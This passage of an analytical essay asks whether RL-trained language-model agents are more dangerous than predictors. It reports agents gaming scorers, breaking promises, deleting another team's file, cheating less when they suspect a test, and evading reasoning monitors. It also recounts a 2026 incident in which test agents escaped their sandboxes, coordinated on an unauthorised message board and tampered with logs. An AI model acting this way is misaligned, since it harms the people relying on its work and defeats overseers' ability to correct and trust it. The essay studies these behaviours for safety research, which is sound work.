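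The best reply in that discussion is that there is no sharp line, but a system's position along the scale still matters. At one end, developers train a system for years on a company's share price, with constant feedback from the market. At the other end, a system's training depends only on its outputs, never on what they cause. The first system will almost certainly be a powerful agent if it works well. The second might become one by accident, but its training has not selected it for getting results. This fits the evidence on base models, which can behave like agents but show no sign of lasting goals.

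One commenter suggested that if a predictor needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same level of ability, the extra training could produce some of the agency that the design was meant to avoid. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

### Whether people will build agents anyway

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that even if somebody built a perfectly safe oracle, agents would be worth more because they don't have to wait for people. For example, a trading firm whose staff approve every trade will lose to one whose program trades by itself. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and what to look up.

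The second part of this argument has held up well. Reasoning models and search agents like KARL's learned to make such choices through reinforcement learning, so many of the best systems for answering questions have already had some of the training that agents get, even when their users see only the answers.

Steve thought the competition argument supported oracles instead. If an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent. Since there will always be some design that is more powerful and less safe, people will have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because the rule would be clear. A general AI would be allowed to put pixels on a screen and do nothing else, and outside auditors might be able to check this. A rule about how cautious an agent has to be would be much harder to enforce.

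Steve also expected that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would be harder than removing an agent's restraints, though he was unsure how high the barrier would be. His expectation now looks doubtful, because Qin and colleagues have built working agents from base models without changing the weights.

The proposed rule is clear, but a commenter pointed out that keeping a person technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. Someone who approves hundreds of suggestions a day will probably stop reading them. Companies also have good reasons to remove the person, and many already sell agents that work without one.

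In a 2026 interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents. Part of Bengio's response has been to offer one. He now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though the formal safety case doesn't cover that step. Critics mentioned in the interview's introduction also doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

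Using the predictor as a guardrail avoids part of Gwern's objection, because companies could keep their agents and let the predictor block dangerous actions. But someone has to decide how much risk justifies blocking an action. A company that set a strict limit would lose some useful work to a competitor with a looser one, so companies would face commercial pressure to loosen their limits.

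## How the risks change when the system acts

The questioner on LessWrong ended by asking whether language models would have different properties and dangers once reinforcement learning (RL) turned them into agents that did more than chat for a few turns. They do, but RL directly causes only part of the difference. An agent's outputs take effect without a person in between, and its mistakes and aims can persist for hundreds of steps. Both would be true of any capable model in a scaffold, even one trained without RL. RL may add aims that the developers didn't intend.

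### Acting without a person in between

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams of programmers shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

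A chatbot might have recommended deleting the same file, but a person would then have had to type the command and might have noticed whose file it was. Having a person carry out the command gives some protection against obvious errors, but little against flaws in a plan that nobody understands.

When agents take many actions quickly, it is expensive to have a person review each one. Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, and one in 50,000 destroys something valuable, causing four losses a day. Reviewers who caught three of the four would be useful, but at ten seconds per action the company would need about 70 of them working full time.

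RL contributes to this indirectly, because training that makes agents reliable also makes companies willing to stop monitoring them. In 2023, few people would have let AutoGPT work on their files unsupervised, because it rarely finished a task.

### Persistence

A chatbot's wrong answer does no further harm if the reader ignores it. An agent's mistake stays in the text the model continues from and makes further mistakes more likely. A note the agent saves can also carry an unwanted aim into later sessions.

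RL reduces some of this risk, since the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained got better at recovering from errors. But the same skill could be a problem when the obstacle is deliberate, such as a refused permission. To a model in a scaffold, a refused permission looks much like a bug, because both appear as a line of text reporting that the last command failed. If getting round obstacles led to reward in training, the model may learn to get round both.

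### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were attempting a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs.

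About 1,200 agents took part in this exchange on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they sent more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the evaluation. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. An agent that is after solutions can stop once it has them, but these agents already had a way to cheat and were trying to find out what the scorer would accept. This aim is strange because an evaluation normally doesn't adjust the network's parameters, so a high score would have brought the agents no benefit. A network that had been rewarded for high scores in thousands of similar environments might pursue them anyway.

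That explanation is plausible but unproven. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and inferred the motive from what the agents wrote and did. An agent told to score as well as possible might also treat the scorer as part of the puzzle, without any lasting interest in scores. METR's report describes one agent that judged the others' activity malicious and refused to join, so even agents on the same evaluation didn't all act the same way.

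A chatbot with the same leaning could at most have told its user how to fool the scorer. The break-in required tools, days of persistence and no one checking each step. The Decoder also reported that Anthropic has described similar incidents, in which agents escaped from their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies, and it asked companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training had produced those motives.

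### Testing whether a model works for its grader

A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one that tries to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Researchers call trying to get a high score reward-seeking. To detect it, they have to find out what the model does when the grader rewards something the developers don't intend.

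Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and company style guides, and trained the model under study to predict them, as in pretraining. They chose this over describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may not believe such a prompt, or may recognise it as a test.

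In one pair of experiments, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code, while the company's leadership insisted on double ones. The two work equally well in the programming language Python. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

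The test works only if the documents describe a conflict between the two parties' preferences. Early trials failed because the documents described only one party's preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. Similarly, a model that acts only to please users might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too.

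Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the two copies as

Δ = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). *R*₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. It did worst on the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

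They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during RL aimed only at making the model more capable. Over 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, the leadership or European law. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever it read. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

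### Keeping a promise

Because the use of quotation marks is harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then received a programming task that it could finish only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

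| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change in belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

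The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect. It stopped most of the lying, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost. A reward-seeking model can thus be very honest while it expects honesty to earn reward, but it may stop being honest if that expectation changes.

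The versions of o3 tested had received no safety training, so these results don't show how the released model behaves. The method also doesn't distinguish between a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. And the result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL with checkable rewards, and found no such effect. Olmo's developers probably used much less RL than OpenAI did, which might explain the difference.

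Models that have learned to cheat show the effect more strongly. On one of the coding styles, the original gpt-oss-120b followed the grader 33 percentage points more often than it followed other parties. The gap was 86 points for a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 points for the version trained to cheat.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

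The way RL updates a network partly explains how RL could produce such a tendency. Suppose the network makes eight attempts at a task, and in four of them it writes a remark about what the grader will probably check. Three of those four succeed, compared with one of the others. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, each success has an *A* of +1 and each failure −1, so the values of *A* add up to +2 for the attempts with the remark and −2 for the rest. Training therefore makes the remark more likely, even if it contributed nothing and merely tended to occur in good attempts, because the reward applies to the whole attempt.

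Thinking about the grader can be very useful to a model when the grader has flaws. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which researchers trained models in four games with hidden loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

The usual remedy for a bad habit is more varied training. For example, one well-known program learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level because the coin it had to collect was always there. Putting the coin in different places breaks the link between running right and reward. Varying the tasks can't separate pleasing the grader from reward, though, because the grader gives the reward.

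Varied training environments may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, which presents a toy model of training, proposes this as a hypothesis. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each useful habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and that each update increases the weight of any successful strategy by 10%. If 100 updates all come from one environment, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays 1,000 times as likely. If the updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments that each need a different habit, each habit gets only ten updates and grows by a factor of 2.6. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so it gets all 100 updates, grows by a factor of nearly 14,000, and ends up about five times as likely as any one habit.

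Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to replace such stories with measurement. Teun van der Weij is the lead author, with co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against real RL runs.

In the invented example, reward-seeking spread because it worked in every environment. Doing what the person who set the task intended also works in every environment, if graders reward it. Varied training should therefore favour both. Which gains more depends on how often they lead to different scores, which in turn depends on how many graders have flaws that a model can find. We also can't use a theory of how traits spread to determine what a reward-seeking model would do where there is no grader.

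### How dangerous a reward-seeker would be

People who worry about AI takeover have mostly focused on schemers, systems that hide a long-term goal and work against their developers to achieve it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seekers and similar systems are more likely to arise than schemers but easier to defend against. A reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so different copies generally don't share a goal. Many such systems would also settle for something developers could easily provide. But if these systems became far more intelligent than people, they would still pose an enormous risk of escaping human control.

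The July incident complicates the point about copies. Each agent had its own attempt and its own score, yet hundreds of them worked together for days. The same scorer was an obstacle to all of them, so they could cooperate without sharing a goal in any deep sense.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour, and that any of them arising is far from certain. Developers can make good motives more competitive, for example by inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable in this case. Openly asking for insecure code had a similar effect in the experiments described earlier. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting helps only partly.

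### Why some agents cheat much more than others

Gray Swan found that capable agents cheat at very different rates. Its test puts each model through 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which the agent fools the scoring system, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. If acting by itself made models untrustworthy, we would expect these rates to be broadly similar.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
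|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models can act, and their developers have very probably trained them with RL, yet Google's models alone range from 8% to almost 63%. This spread suggests that the details of training matter much more than whether a system is an agent. We can't tell which details matter, because the models also differ in size, data and general ability. A stronger model may cheat less simply because it can do more of the tasks honestly.

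A low rate of misbehaviour in a test also doesn't guarantee a low rate in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and told the model, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

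This was a quick and tentative experiment on one task. The line might also work as a hint that cheating is unwelcome, in which case the model was following instructions rather than hiding anything. But the result is what we would expect of a model that behaves well when it thinks it is being graded. On peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test, so the choice of scenarios evidently matters a great deal. An average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others.

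*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Training can apparently make cheating much rarer, but nobody has yet shown that training can eliminate it.

### The argument that language agents are safer

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini reached nearly the opposite conclusion about agents. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they argued that building agents around language models makes catastrophe less likely than building them in other ways. The agents they had in mind store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next.

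This has three advantages over an agent trained from scratch by reward. A developer can state the goal in words instead of devising a reward formula that might reward the wrong thing. The model has already learned roughly what the words mean, so it is less likely to learn a strange substitute for the goal, as the program in the video game did. People can also read the agent's plan and change it if they don't like it.

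The argument was a good one for the agents of 2023, which were mostly chat models in a scaffold. Since then, developers have used RL to train models on long tasks, which brings back the reward formula that the argument left out. A model's behavior now depends on what training rewarded as well as on the goal in the prompt, and the two can conflict. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 understood both its promise and its task, which were in plain English, but it still broke the promise most of the time unless it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

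Readable plans are still partly an advantage. The late version of o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader wanted, and METR could reconstruct much of the July incident because the agents had coordinated in writing. But a written record helps prevent harm only if someone reads it in time, and the agents' activity went on for days. The records also weren't fully trustworthy, since 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

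Limits on latent planning support the argument too, because a model that can look only a few steps ahead without writing has trouble hiding a complicated plot. Reward-seeking is harder to catch this way because it doesn't require planning ahead. A slight preference for whatever the grader rewards can affect each decision separately. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the versions of o3 mentioned the grader in at most 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in at least 39%, so in at least 7% they aimed at the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

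The newest models may be even harder to supervise by reading their reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on its November models. According to that report, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The same model cheated least in Gray Swan's test. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

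### A predictor at the core

Others make a related case that doesn't depend on reading plans. They argue that a pretrained network is mainly a predictor and that predictors are much safer than systems built to pursue goals. On this view, an agent built around a predictor has goals only because the network is playing a character, and those goals should have little influence on the network as a whole. Such an agent should then be easier to align than one that learned everything from reward.

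The argument assumes that the scaffold doesn't keep the network playing one character for a whole task. Most agents violate this assumption. A coding agent plays the same character for hundreds of steps, and RL then strengthens whatever that character did in successful attempts. Scientist AI keeps its predictor separate from outcome-based training, so the argument applies to it much better than to ordinary agents.

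The weaker claim that a model's behavior before RL affects what RL does to it still seems right. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model of training to show what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 60 of 100 attempts and cheats successfully in five. If both kinds of success earn the same reward, training reinforces honest solutions 12 times as often, and their lead grows. A developer who starts with a well-behaved model therefore has an advantage.

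But this works only on tasks that the model can do honestly. If none of its 100 attempts solves a task honestly and five pass by cheating, only cheating is rewarded, however rare it was at the start. Developers who train agents on the hardest tasks they can find will produce many such cases unless their graders can recognise cheating.
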